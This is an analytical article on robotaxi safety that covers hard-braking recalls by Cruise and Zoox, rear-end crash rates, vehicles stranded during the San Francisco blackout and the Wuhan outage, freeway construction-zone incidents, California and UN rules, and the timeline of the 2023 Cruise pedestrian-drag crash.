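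In August 2024 Cruise filed recall 24E067, which covered all 1,194 of its American vehicles. According to the recall report, the cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up behind. The report gives three possible causes: the software wrongly predicted the follower's path, the sensors became less precise because the follower was so near, or the software responded mistakenly to something ahead that was unrelated to the follower.

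The first two causes are odd because the follower triggered the braking. Braking is nearly always the wrong response to a vehicle about to hit the car from behind, since it raises the closing speed. Braking makes sense if the follower is about to overtake and cut in, which the software may have been predicting. In that case, the prediction caused the most harm when the rider stayed behind the car.

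Cruise disputed that a recall was needed. Insurance Journal reported that the company agreed to one only to resolve the investigation. Cruise said data it had given NHTSA showed that its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers do, but the recall report does not include the data. Even if the claim is correct, it does not rule out a software defect that injures cyclists.

The recall also did not change how the cars drove, because Cruise had already replaced the software in updates during 2023 and in the months after it stopped operating in October 2023. NHTSA asked for the recall in July 2024 on the basis of those updates, and closed the case after Cruise provided data showing less hard braking.

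### The Zoox investigation

The Zoox case began with two motorcycle crashes four days apart, both involving test cars with safety drivers. According to the chronology Zoox filed with its recall, the first happened in Las Vegas on 24 April 2024. The car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating behind it, apparently to overtake, ran into the car.

Shepardson and Sophia report that this fault could arise when a cyclist was in or near a crosswalk and the Zoox's traffic light had just turned green. A sudden stop is particularly risky then because drivers behind expect the car to pull away.

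The second crash was in San Francisco on 28 April. A motorcyclist who was lane-splitting, or riding between lines of cars, came up quickly behind the Zoox and moved across from its left side to its right. The Zoox's software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. This closely resembles the first of Cruise's three causes.

NHTSA opened investigation PE24015 on 10 May 2024. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), attributes four collisions partly to Zoox's vehicles, two more than the company's chronology describes. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury. In March 2025 Zoox filed recall 25E019, saying its software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), the recall covered 258 vehicles, and Zoox had finished updating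 its driverless fleet by 7 November 2024.

Zoox, like Cruise, had argued against calling the problem a defect. Its preliminary view was that the situations were unlikely and the severity low, and it said that neither fault had recurred after 28 April or ever occurred on its driverless cars. Calling the situations unlikely is reasonable for a fleet of 258, but the same faults would occur regularly in a large fleet. The claim of low severity is harder to accept because three of the four collisions injured someone.

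Across the two investigations, NHTSA found that robotaxis had contributed to 14 crashes. Eight involved a vulnerable road user, and seven of those caused an injury. None of the six other crashes did. The numbers are small, but the pattern is expected, because a motorcyclist who hits a stationary car at 16 mph lacks the seat belt, airbag and crumple zone that protect a driver in the same collision.

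### Are automated vehicles hit more often?

In many robotaxi crashes, another vehicle hits the robotaxi from behind. Understanding AI found that this happened in 48 of the 78 serious Waymo crashes it reviewed. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025), rear-end scenarios of all kinds made up 191 of 322 crashes, or 59%.

A high share of rear-end crashes does not establish that automated vehicles are hit from behind unusually often. If a human driver has ten crashes, two of which are hits from behind, an automated vehicle that drives the same distance and avoids the other eight is hit from behind just as often, but those hits make up all of its crashes. To tell whether sudden braking is associated with more crashes, researchers need the number of hits from behind per mile.

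The best independent estimate comes from IIHS. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. At the time, robotaxi operators had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers often reported nothing. The researchers therefore read each crash narrative and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

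In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The study therefore gives no evidence that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, but it cannot quite rule out that the rates are the same.

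Comparing companies by the share of their crashes that were front-to-rear can be misleading. These crashes made up 30% of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes and only 17% of Cruise's, although Cruise was the one that recalled its software for hard braking. Cruise's share was lower because it had proportionally more crashes of other kinds, such as side impacts at junctions. The figures don't show which company's cars were hit more often per mile, because Cruise's mileage is missing.

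*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage data by comparing how often driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind, using 828 incidents from all operators between 2021 and 2024. In rear-end crashes with a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, with a confidence interval of 5 to 23. For human drivers the figure is 100. When the dominant operator was excluded, the estimate was 14, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 45.

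A ratio this low could mean that automated vehicles rarely hit others or that others often hit them. Jang's method assumes that how often a vehicle is hit reflects how much it is on the road. PARTS made the same assumption for AEB, and abrupt braking would undermine it in the same way here. Jang argues that the data show no such bias, because automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for human-driven ones. This is weak reassurance, because the robotaxi in the worked example was still rolling when the rider hit it, and a fleet that braked abruptly might well be hit while moving more often than other cars.

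Waymo's safety data hub covers far more miles than either study. It compares crash rates over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human crash rates on surface streets in the same areas. It uses the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal paper on the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the estimate of about 169 for human drivers. They were in 34 front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment, 41% fewer than the estimate of 57 for human drivers. These reductions are large, but smaller than those for injury crashes of all types (82%) and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (96%).

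The hub does not separate crashes in which a Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, but Jang's ratio allows a rough estimate. Each two-car rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so about 85 of the 169 expected crashes would be hits from behind. If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's 88 crashes, about 79 of them were hits from behind, which is 7% fewer than expected and well within chance. Even if all 88 were hits from behind, that would be only about 4% more than expected.

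Waymo's cars are therefore probably hit from behind about as often as cars with human drivers, or somewhat less often. Most of the improvement in rear-end crashes seems to come from Waymo's cars rarely hitting the vehicle ahead. But an average rate cannot rule out crashes caused by needless braking. A robotaxi that always slowed early and predictably might be hit much less often than the average car, and some needless hard stops could cancel part of that gain without pushing the total above the human rate.

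The crash narratives also call for caution, because the operators write them and their wording can affect who appears to have hit whom. When Jang had a language model read the narratives, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle did the striking. Teoh and colleagues also worked from narratives, but had three people code them and settled disagreements by discussion. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes that involve contact with the Waymo. If a motorcyclist swerved to avoid a braking robotaxi and hit a parked car, the crash would not count, although police data on human drivers have the same gap.

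How the studies classify cyclists and motorcyclists matters more, because riders were hurt in the NHTSA cases. Waymo counts crashes with riders separately, as do Teoh and colleagues, so their rear-end figures exclude motorcycles that run into the back of a robotaxi. Waymo's totals for those categories are reassuring, with 8 motorcycle and 9 cyclist crashes with injuries, against 43 and 65 expected. Even if the rider hit the robotaxi from behind in every case, that would be 17 such crashes in 271 million miles.

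These findings cannot be extended to Cruise or Zoox, which have not published enough mileage for a similar comparison. Almost all the evidence on rates is about one company, while other companies issued the two hard-braking recalls.

It is also unclear how many rear-end crashes were related to braking. Of the 48 in Understanding AI's review, 24 happened while the Waymo was stopped at a sign or traffic light. In another 13 the Waymo was moving, and in six it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Its braking is most likely to have mattered in those 19. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* likewise counts 105 crashes with the lead vehicle stopped and 35 with it decelerating. However, a car counted as "stopped" may have waited at a red light for a minute or halted abruptly half a second before the impact.

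### The argument that the follower is at fault

The obvious defence of a robotaxi hit from behind is that the other driver should have left more room. This argument has four steps.

1. Drivers must leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.
2. An attentive driver who leaves that much room will not hit the vehicle ahead, however hard it brakes.
3. So anyone who hits a braking robotaxi was too close or not paying attention, and is at fault.
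4. If the person behind is at fault, the robotaxi's braking did not cause the harm.

Any car may have to stop for a child, and the drivers behind it should allow for that. When one car hits another from behind, American courts usually presume that the rear driver was negligent, though evidence about what the front driver did can overturn the presumption.

The second is true of ordinary following. At 20 mph a two-second gap is about 18 metres, and the rider in the worked example needed only 9.9. It is less convincing when the follower has not had a chance to choose the gap, for example because another car has just moved into the space or the robotaxi has just changed lanes. Lane-splitting is legal in California, and a motorcyclist who does it passes very close to other vehicles. Whether the rider in the San Francisco crash was careless depends on speed and positioning, which Zoox's brief account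 does not establish. The third step therefore holds for most rear-end crashes but not necessarily for all.

The argument fails at the fourth step, which confuses legal fault with causal contribution. Legal fault concerns who broke a duty and who should pay, while causal contribution concerns what would have happened otherwise. In the worked example, the crash would not have happened if the rider had been ten metres back or if the robotaxi had braked at 3 m/s², so the short gap and the hard stop were both causes. The injury would still be induced harm even if a court put all of the blame on the rider.

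Teoh and colleagues coded which vehicle struck the other separately from which vehicle was the primary contributor to the crash. Among 53 police-reportable front-to-rear crashes from all operators, including some with safety drivers, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only three, but the researchers judged that it was, or may have been, the primary contributor in seven. In at least four crashes, then, the automated vehicle may have been mainly responsible even though it did not strike the other vehicle.

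A defender of robotaxis could argue that the fourth step is unnecessary, and the argument is strong when somebody is in front of the car. If cars had to brake gently for the sake of tailgaters, they would sometimes hit pedestrians who had done nothing wrong, and it seems unfair to move the danger from careless people to careful ones. The argument doesn't apply when the car brakes for nothing, since no pedestrian benefits and the rider behind may still be hurt. Manufacturers also know that people follow too closely, so they can foresee these crashes. NHTSA did not discuss who was legally at fault in the crashes in either of its closing summaries.

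The difference between fault and cause also matters when reading insurance data. Waymo says that fault is "a legal determination" and counts every crash regardless of it, which is the right way to measure harm. But it also cites a study of liability claims over 25 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Liability claims largely depend on who was at fault. If a robotaxi braked for a shadow and a motorcyclist hit it from behind and broke a leg, there might never be a claim against the operator, because the insurers could decide that the motorcyclist had been following too closely.

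## Robotaxis that stop in traffic and stay there

A robotaxi that brakes unnecessarily usually starts moving again within seconds. If it stays stopped, every driver who arrives afterwards has to notice it and find a way around it. The stop can also harm people who never see the car, such as a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind it.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The term minimal risk condition comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A Level 4 car must be able to reach this condition without human help, for example after a sensor fails or when it leaves the area its makers designed it for.

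Under J3016, a minimal risk condition is any "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash, with no limit on the risk that remains. This requires much less than the term probably suggests to most people, which is a car parked at the kerb with its hazard lights on. One of the standard's notes expressly allows a stop in the car's current path of travel. By that reading, the Waymo that halted in a lane of US 101 had arguably reached a minimal risk condition two minutes before the crash.

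A 2022 essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) argues that this makes the definition circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a car can reach in the circumstances, any car that can stop will always reach it. Nothing would then separate Level 4 from Level 3, where the car drives itself but a human must be ready to take over, because a typical Level 3 car can also stop in its lane if the human doesn't respond.

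The essay proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best the car can do with all its limitations, including any fault in its driving system. The expected condition is the best a working driving system could do with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, nobody could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets both standards. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors but leaves the wheels and engine working, a stop in the lane may be the best the damaged system can manage, although a working system could have reached the shoulder. The car should still stop in the lane, but under this proposal the stop would count as a failure of the driving system.

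Engineers would then have to decide which parts belong to the driving system. This is tricky, according to the essay, since a brake actuator could be classified either way. The distinction still seems worth making, because without it an operator whose car is blocking a junction can truthfully report that the car reached its minimal risk condition.

### Stopping in the lane, pulling over or driving on

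Cars generally have to do more driving to reach a safer stopping place, possibly with the fault that made them give up the trip.

| Fallback | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and steering if the road bends | Traffic from behind, and a blocked road |
| Pull over | Sensors that cover the space beside and behind the car | Hitting a cyclist or another car on the way, or finding no room |
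| Drive on to a safer place | Nearly everything, for longer | Driving in traffic with a fault |

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for these manoeuvres, treats stopping in a straight line and stopping within the lane as the two simplest types. The best choice depends on the fault and the road. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives the example of a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, which might move to the hard shoulder and slow down gently. A low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances ahead, might instead stop at once.

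The risk of a crash also grows with the length of the stop. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 vehicles an hour use a lane and that one driver in 20,000 fails to avoid a stationary car. If the car moves again after two minutes, about 13 vehicles will have come up behind it, and the chance of a crash is about 0.07%. If it stays for 30 minutes, the figures are 200 vehicles and about 1%.

A robotaxi travelling at 15 mph would take about 45 seconds to reach a side street 300 metres ahead. If driving there with a faulty sensor carried a 0.3% chance of a crash, driving on would be worse than a two-minute stop but better than a half-hour one. So whether the car should stop or drive on depends on how soon help will come, which the software usually cannot determine at that point.

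### The freezing robot problem

A robotaxi can also stop when all its parts are working, because its software finds no path it rates as safe. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. They studied robots moving through crowds, but a car at a busy crossing faces much the same task.

The planning software predicts where each nearby person will be over the next few seconds and rejects any path that comes too close. Predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, so the area each person might occupy grows. Eventually these areas merge and cover every route.

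If pedestrians are crossing a road six metres apart, a car two metres wide can pass midway between two of them with two metres to spare on each side. But if the software's estimate of their walking speed could be wrong by half a metre per second, each person might be two metres from the predicted spot after four seconds, leaving no room to spare. The software will therefore reject any route that takes longer than four seconds to clear, even if the pedestrians are walking steadily.

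Trautman and Krause argued that in a dense enough crowd, a robot would freeze even if it could predict each person's path perfectly, because those paths would leave no room for it. People get through crowds because others shift slightly to let them pass. Their remedy was to predict everyone's movements jointly, including how people would respond to the robot. This is risky for a car, because a driver who edges into a crossing is relying on every pedestrian to give way, and one may not.

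Whether a car freezes also depends on how its software scores standing still. If the software counts a stationary car as harmless, it ranks stopping above any path that carries even a slight risk. Counting a stationary car as harmless is a reasonable approximation on a quiet side street, but not in the middle of a junction.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's fleet there at about 1,000 cars. Many stopped at or in the middle of junctions with their hazard lights blinking, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

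One passenger told Fortune (2025) that many people were crossing the street because the lights were out, and that he believed the car "just didn't know what to do". He tried for about three minutes to reach customer support, which was overwhelmed with calls, then got out. His description sounds like the freezing robot problem, but he was guessing at the cause, and Waymo gave a different explanation.

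Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes sends a request to remote assistance, the staff who advise it from a distance, to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars stood waiting for answers.

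The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, reports that Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Those stops add up to at least 53 hours. There was roughly one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, though some may have happened away from dark signals, or in jams that would have held up any driver.

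Waymo paused its service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. According to Axios, tow truck operators said they spent hours towing Waymos before service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the remote staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith listed other possible causes: the cars might have rejected the staff's advice, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account suggests that there were too many requests for the available staff, but it does not rule out lost connections or poor sorting as contributing causes.

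Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete. The software determined how often a car needed help and where it waited for an answer, so the staffing shortage alone doesn't explain why the cars were standing in junctions.

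### How a small overload becomes a long wait

Waymo has not published enough to reconstruct the backlog, but an example shows how one can form. Suppose 40 staff can each answer two requests a minute, or 80 in total. If 100 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 minutes.

| Requests per minute | Waiting after 30 minutes | Delay for a new request |
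|---|---|---|
| 70 | Hardly any | Seconds |
| 90 | 300 | 3.75 minutes |
| 100 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| 110 | 900 | 11.25 minutes |

An increase of less than a third, from the normal 70 requests a minute to 90, is enough to cause delays of several minutes, even though the staff would seem to have capacity to spare at 70. If requests stayed at 100 a minute for half an hour and then fell to 60, the staff would need another half hour to clear the backlog.

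The example assumes that requests arrive at a steady rate, which would not happen in a fleet the size of Waymo's, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If each of 1,000 cars sent one request for every ten minutes of driving, the backlog would level off at about 200 cars, because the 800 still driving would send 80 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff could answer. However, stopped cars also block junctions, so other robotaxis need help more often. Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival works badly in that case, because the car at the front of the jam has to move first.

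Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that it was refining them to match its current scale. A check that takes a few seconds when a handful of cars are on the road can take many minutes when a thousand cars need it at once. Staffing for the average day does not help much, because a blackout affects the whole fleet together.

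After the blackout, the company began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example, cutting requests by a fifth would stop the queue from growing, just as hiring ten more people would. The change makes sense if the staff were nearly always confirming what the car had already planned, which seems likely. But it removes a check, and it may do little in an earthquake, the case that worries Koopman, because information about power cuts doesn't show whether there is rubble on the road.

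### The Wuhan outage

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go in several cities. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to The Star's *Robotaxi outage caused by 'system failure'* (2026).

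One Baidu robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. Its passenger, Lu Guanggu, described the experience in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

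Police reported no injuries. Videos online appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars. Officials do not seem to have published a count of collisions.

The official cause was a "system failure", and no fuller finding appears to have followed, so the explanations experts have offered are informed guesses. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops were more likely to come from a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central systems than from the driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that either a communication fault or a weakness in the algorithms triggered a "safe stop" across the fleet.

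In Lu's account, the car left the main carriageway once the in-car emergency system had responded, so whatever triggered the stop, the car was evidently still able to move. If it could have done the same at the start, then the expected condition, in the Stanford essay's terms, was a stop off the carriageway, and the driving system failed to reach it. Zhu similarly said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A lost connection is among the easiest faults for a designer to foresee, and a car that has all its sensors and brakes should be able to get out of the way without help from a remote computer.

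The Chinese authorities responded far more broadly than those in San Francisco had. China stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) attributes the halt to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies. Companies could not expand or start new test projects, and local governments had to strengthen their safety reviews. The halt also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had played no part in the outage. That was harsh on them, but reasonable if regulators suspected that other fleets depended on a central system in the same way.

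### Blocked emergency vehicles

The blackout also showed that emergency services can struggle to get a stopped robotaxi moved. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo acknowledged at a March 2026 hearing that the surge that overwhelmed remote assistance had also slowed the hotline. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear its cars from the streets.

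Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told a state commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". A filing by San Francisco's emergency, fire and police departments describes three events in which robotaxis directly affected the Fire Department's response. That is a small number compared with 1,593 long stops, but the departments caution that their records cannot give a complete picture, and a crew that loses two minutes taking another street may never report it.

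Robotaxis were already stopping in traffic before the blackout. In a letter of January 2023, recounted in the Assembly's paper, the county's transport authority described unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours. It argued that the reported stops were probably a fraction of the total, since most were reported late at night, when few people were about to notice them. That August, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet after its cars had frozen at junctions and blocked emergency responders. Activists also immobilised robotaxis that year by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

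The problem extends beyond San Francisco. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked ambulances in Austin during an active shooter incident, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Gioino also quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, as saying that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis because they had to move the cars themselves. Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the city's crews should not have to do this.

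Fire scenes are difficult for the software as well as for the people who have to work around the car. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi approached a fire behind heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped near the scene, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. First responders later closed two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox said it knew of no similar event.

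In July Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its robotaxis on public roads, adding the ability to detect heavy smoke and respond to it in certain situations. Most human drivers would sensibly stop short of smoke, then turn round or move aside when the fire engines came. A robotaxi must recognise what kind of scene it has reached before it can do the same.

### How dangerous is a stationary robotaxi?

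NHTSA investigated Cruise and concluded that the risk from an immobilised robotaxi depends heavily on where the car has stopped and how easily other drivers can notice it, which depends on whether its hazard lights come on automatically. None of the cases it reviewed led to a crash or an injury.

This is useful evidence that a robotaxi stuck on a city street is rarely hit. Traffic there is slow, drivers expect to find delivery vans and buses in the lane, and a car with flashing lights is easy to see. But NHTSA did not publish the number of incidents, so we cannot use the lack of crashes to calculate an upper limit on the risk, as we could for Tesla's phantom braking.

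The investigation closed in August 2024, before Waymo offered freeway trips to the public. The later crash on US 101, just past an entrance ramp, fits NHTSA's conclusion about location. The Wuhan videos, if genuine, also show that stopped robotaxis get hit. So the finding of no crashes on city streets should not be applied to fast roads.

Crash and injury counts also leave out the harm from blocking an ambulance or fire engine. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by three minutes and the patient's condition worsens as a result, the robotaxi has not hit anyone and may not appear in the medical record. This harm is probably rare, but it could be severe, and nobody has measured it well.

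### Too little caution on freeways

It would be easy to conclude that robotaxis should simply stop less. In November 2026 California regulators acted against the opposite fault.

On 5 November three driverless Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

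*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and a nationwide pause in freeway rides. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. After the November ban, it again paused driverless freeway rides in every market. The ban lasts until the company can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

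Waymo said that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. That is weak reassurance, for the same reason that the absence of known crashes was with phantom braking. A road worker has no protection from a car at freeway speed, and a few harmless incursions are little evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Changing the threshold for stopping would not solve both problems. If cars stopped or requested help at every cone, they would keep out of construction zones, but they would also stop in live freeway lanes and fill the queue for remote assistance. Driving on through anything ambiguous would have got them through San Francisco's dark junctions, but it would also have put them among the road crews. The software has to get better at telling a closed lane from an open one. Until it does, keeping driverless cars off freeways seems right, because both kinds of error are much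 more dangerous there than on city streets.

### Rules on stopping and on reporting stoppages

California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, and several of them respond to the problems seen in San Francisco. Operators must staff a dedicated emergency telephone line with people who can see the car's situation and pick up within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that local emergency officials can close an area to robotaxis electronically, and that operators must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July.

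Answering the dispatcher within 30 seconds would be a great improvement on 53 minutes, but the person who answers still has to get the car moving. If hundreds of cars are waiting for help, the dispatcher may only learn sooner that the road will stay blocked.

Operators must also tell the DMV how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how a car makes a controlled stop if its driving system fails too badly to reach that condition. The department can now restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or road types. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so Cruise's 2023 fleet cut had to be voluntary.

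New rules also require operators to report each "vehicle immobilization" to the DMV, which previously learned of stranded robotaxis only through news reports and social media. Operators must report how long the immobilisation lasted, the speed limit, whether the car blocked emergency vehicles or stood on railway tracks, and whether several of their cars were immobilised at the same time.

The definition leaves a large gap. A stop in an active lane counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, at the scene or remotely. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms that the term requires this kind of manual intervention and covers only cars operating without a driver. If a robotaxi stands in a junction for ten minutes, gets an answer from remote assistance and then drives off by itself, the stop does not seem to count. Waymo's remote staff advise the car but do not drive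 it, so many of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout would probably go unreported under the new rule. A simple time limit, such as two minutes in a live lane for any reason other than traffic or a signal, would cover them.

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185, its first for fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, and must monitor and report on them in service. The regulation will bind only parties to the underlying UN agreement that have not opted out.

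The drafts addressed stopping in two places. One paragraph covered unreasonable disruption to traffic. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that this paragraph still allowed ordinary actions that make others adjust their speed, such as merging from a ramp or slowing for a traffic light. Another provision required reports when a system fails to reach what the UN text calls a "mitigated risk condition".

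The change from "minimal" to "mitigated" makes the name more accurate, because it no longer implies that the remaining risk is small. Smith called the prospect of such a change in J3016 unfortunate, presumably because it would make a stop in a live lane easier to accept. The reporting provision has that weakness. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April, points out that the provision requires no report when a car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place. If the final text kept that wording, a car that halted on an elevated ring road could count as having reached its mitigated risk condition, and its operator would not have to report the stop under that provision.

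## Robotaxis that move after a crash

A collision often leaves a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane, so Cruise designed its cars to pull over by themselves in many such cases. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars pulled over while a woman was trapped underneath it.

### The rule and its premises

The rule for robotaxis is to clear the lane after a minor collision. Many American states tell human drivers to do the same when nobody is hurt and the cars still run. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company's software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

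The case for moving rests on three premises:

1. The software has correctly identified what the car hit, and where on the car the impact was.
2. Nobody is under the car or right beside it.
3. Moving is safer than staying.

A human driver who has scraped another car can check the first two premises by getting out and looking. A robotaxi has only its sensors, and its body blocks their view of much of the ground beneath and close to it. The third premise depends partly on the second, since moving is rarely safer when someone is under the wheels. It also depends on the road, because moving helps a car in a freeway lane much more than one already at the edge of a city street.

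### The Cruise crash, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, with the Cruise in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

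Cruise (2024) released the engineering firm Exponent's analysis of the car's recorded data and an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two documents. Time zero in the table is the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
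| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise's software loses its steady track of her | about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
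| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates | moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel-speed mismatch and begins to stop the car | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The software had tracked the woman for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. Nearly two seconds before that impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software only checked whether either of them would enter the Cruise's own path, not whether they might hit each other.

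After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the car reached her, and it braked because it detected an unidentified object in the lane.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with the firm's own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact. The Nissan hit her about two seconds earlier than that, when the Cruise was about 23 metres short of the spot. But if the software had waited until she was in its lane, it would have had to brake the instant she landed. Exponent said a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

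Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating by 8 mph while the pedestrian was walking across its lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to respond to whatever happened next.

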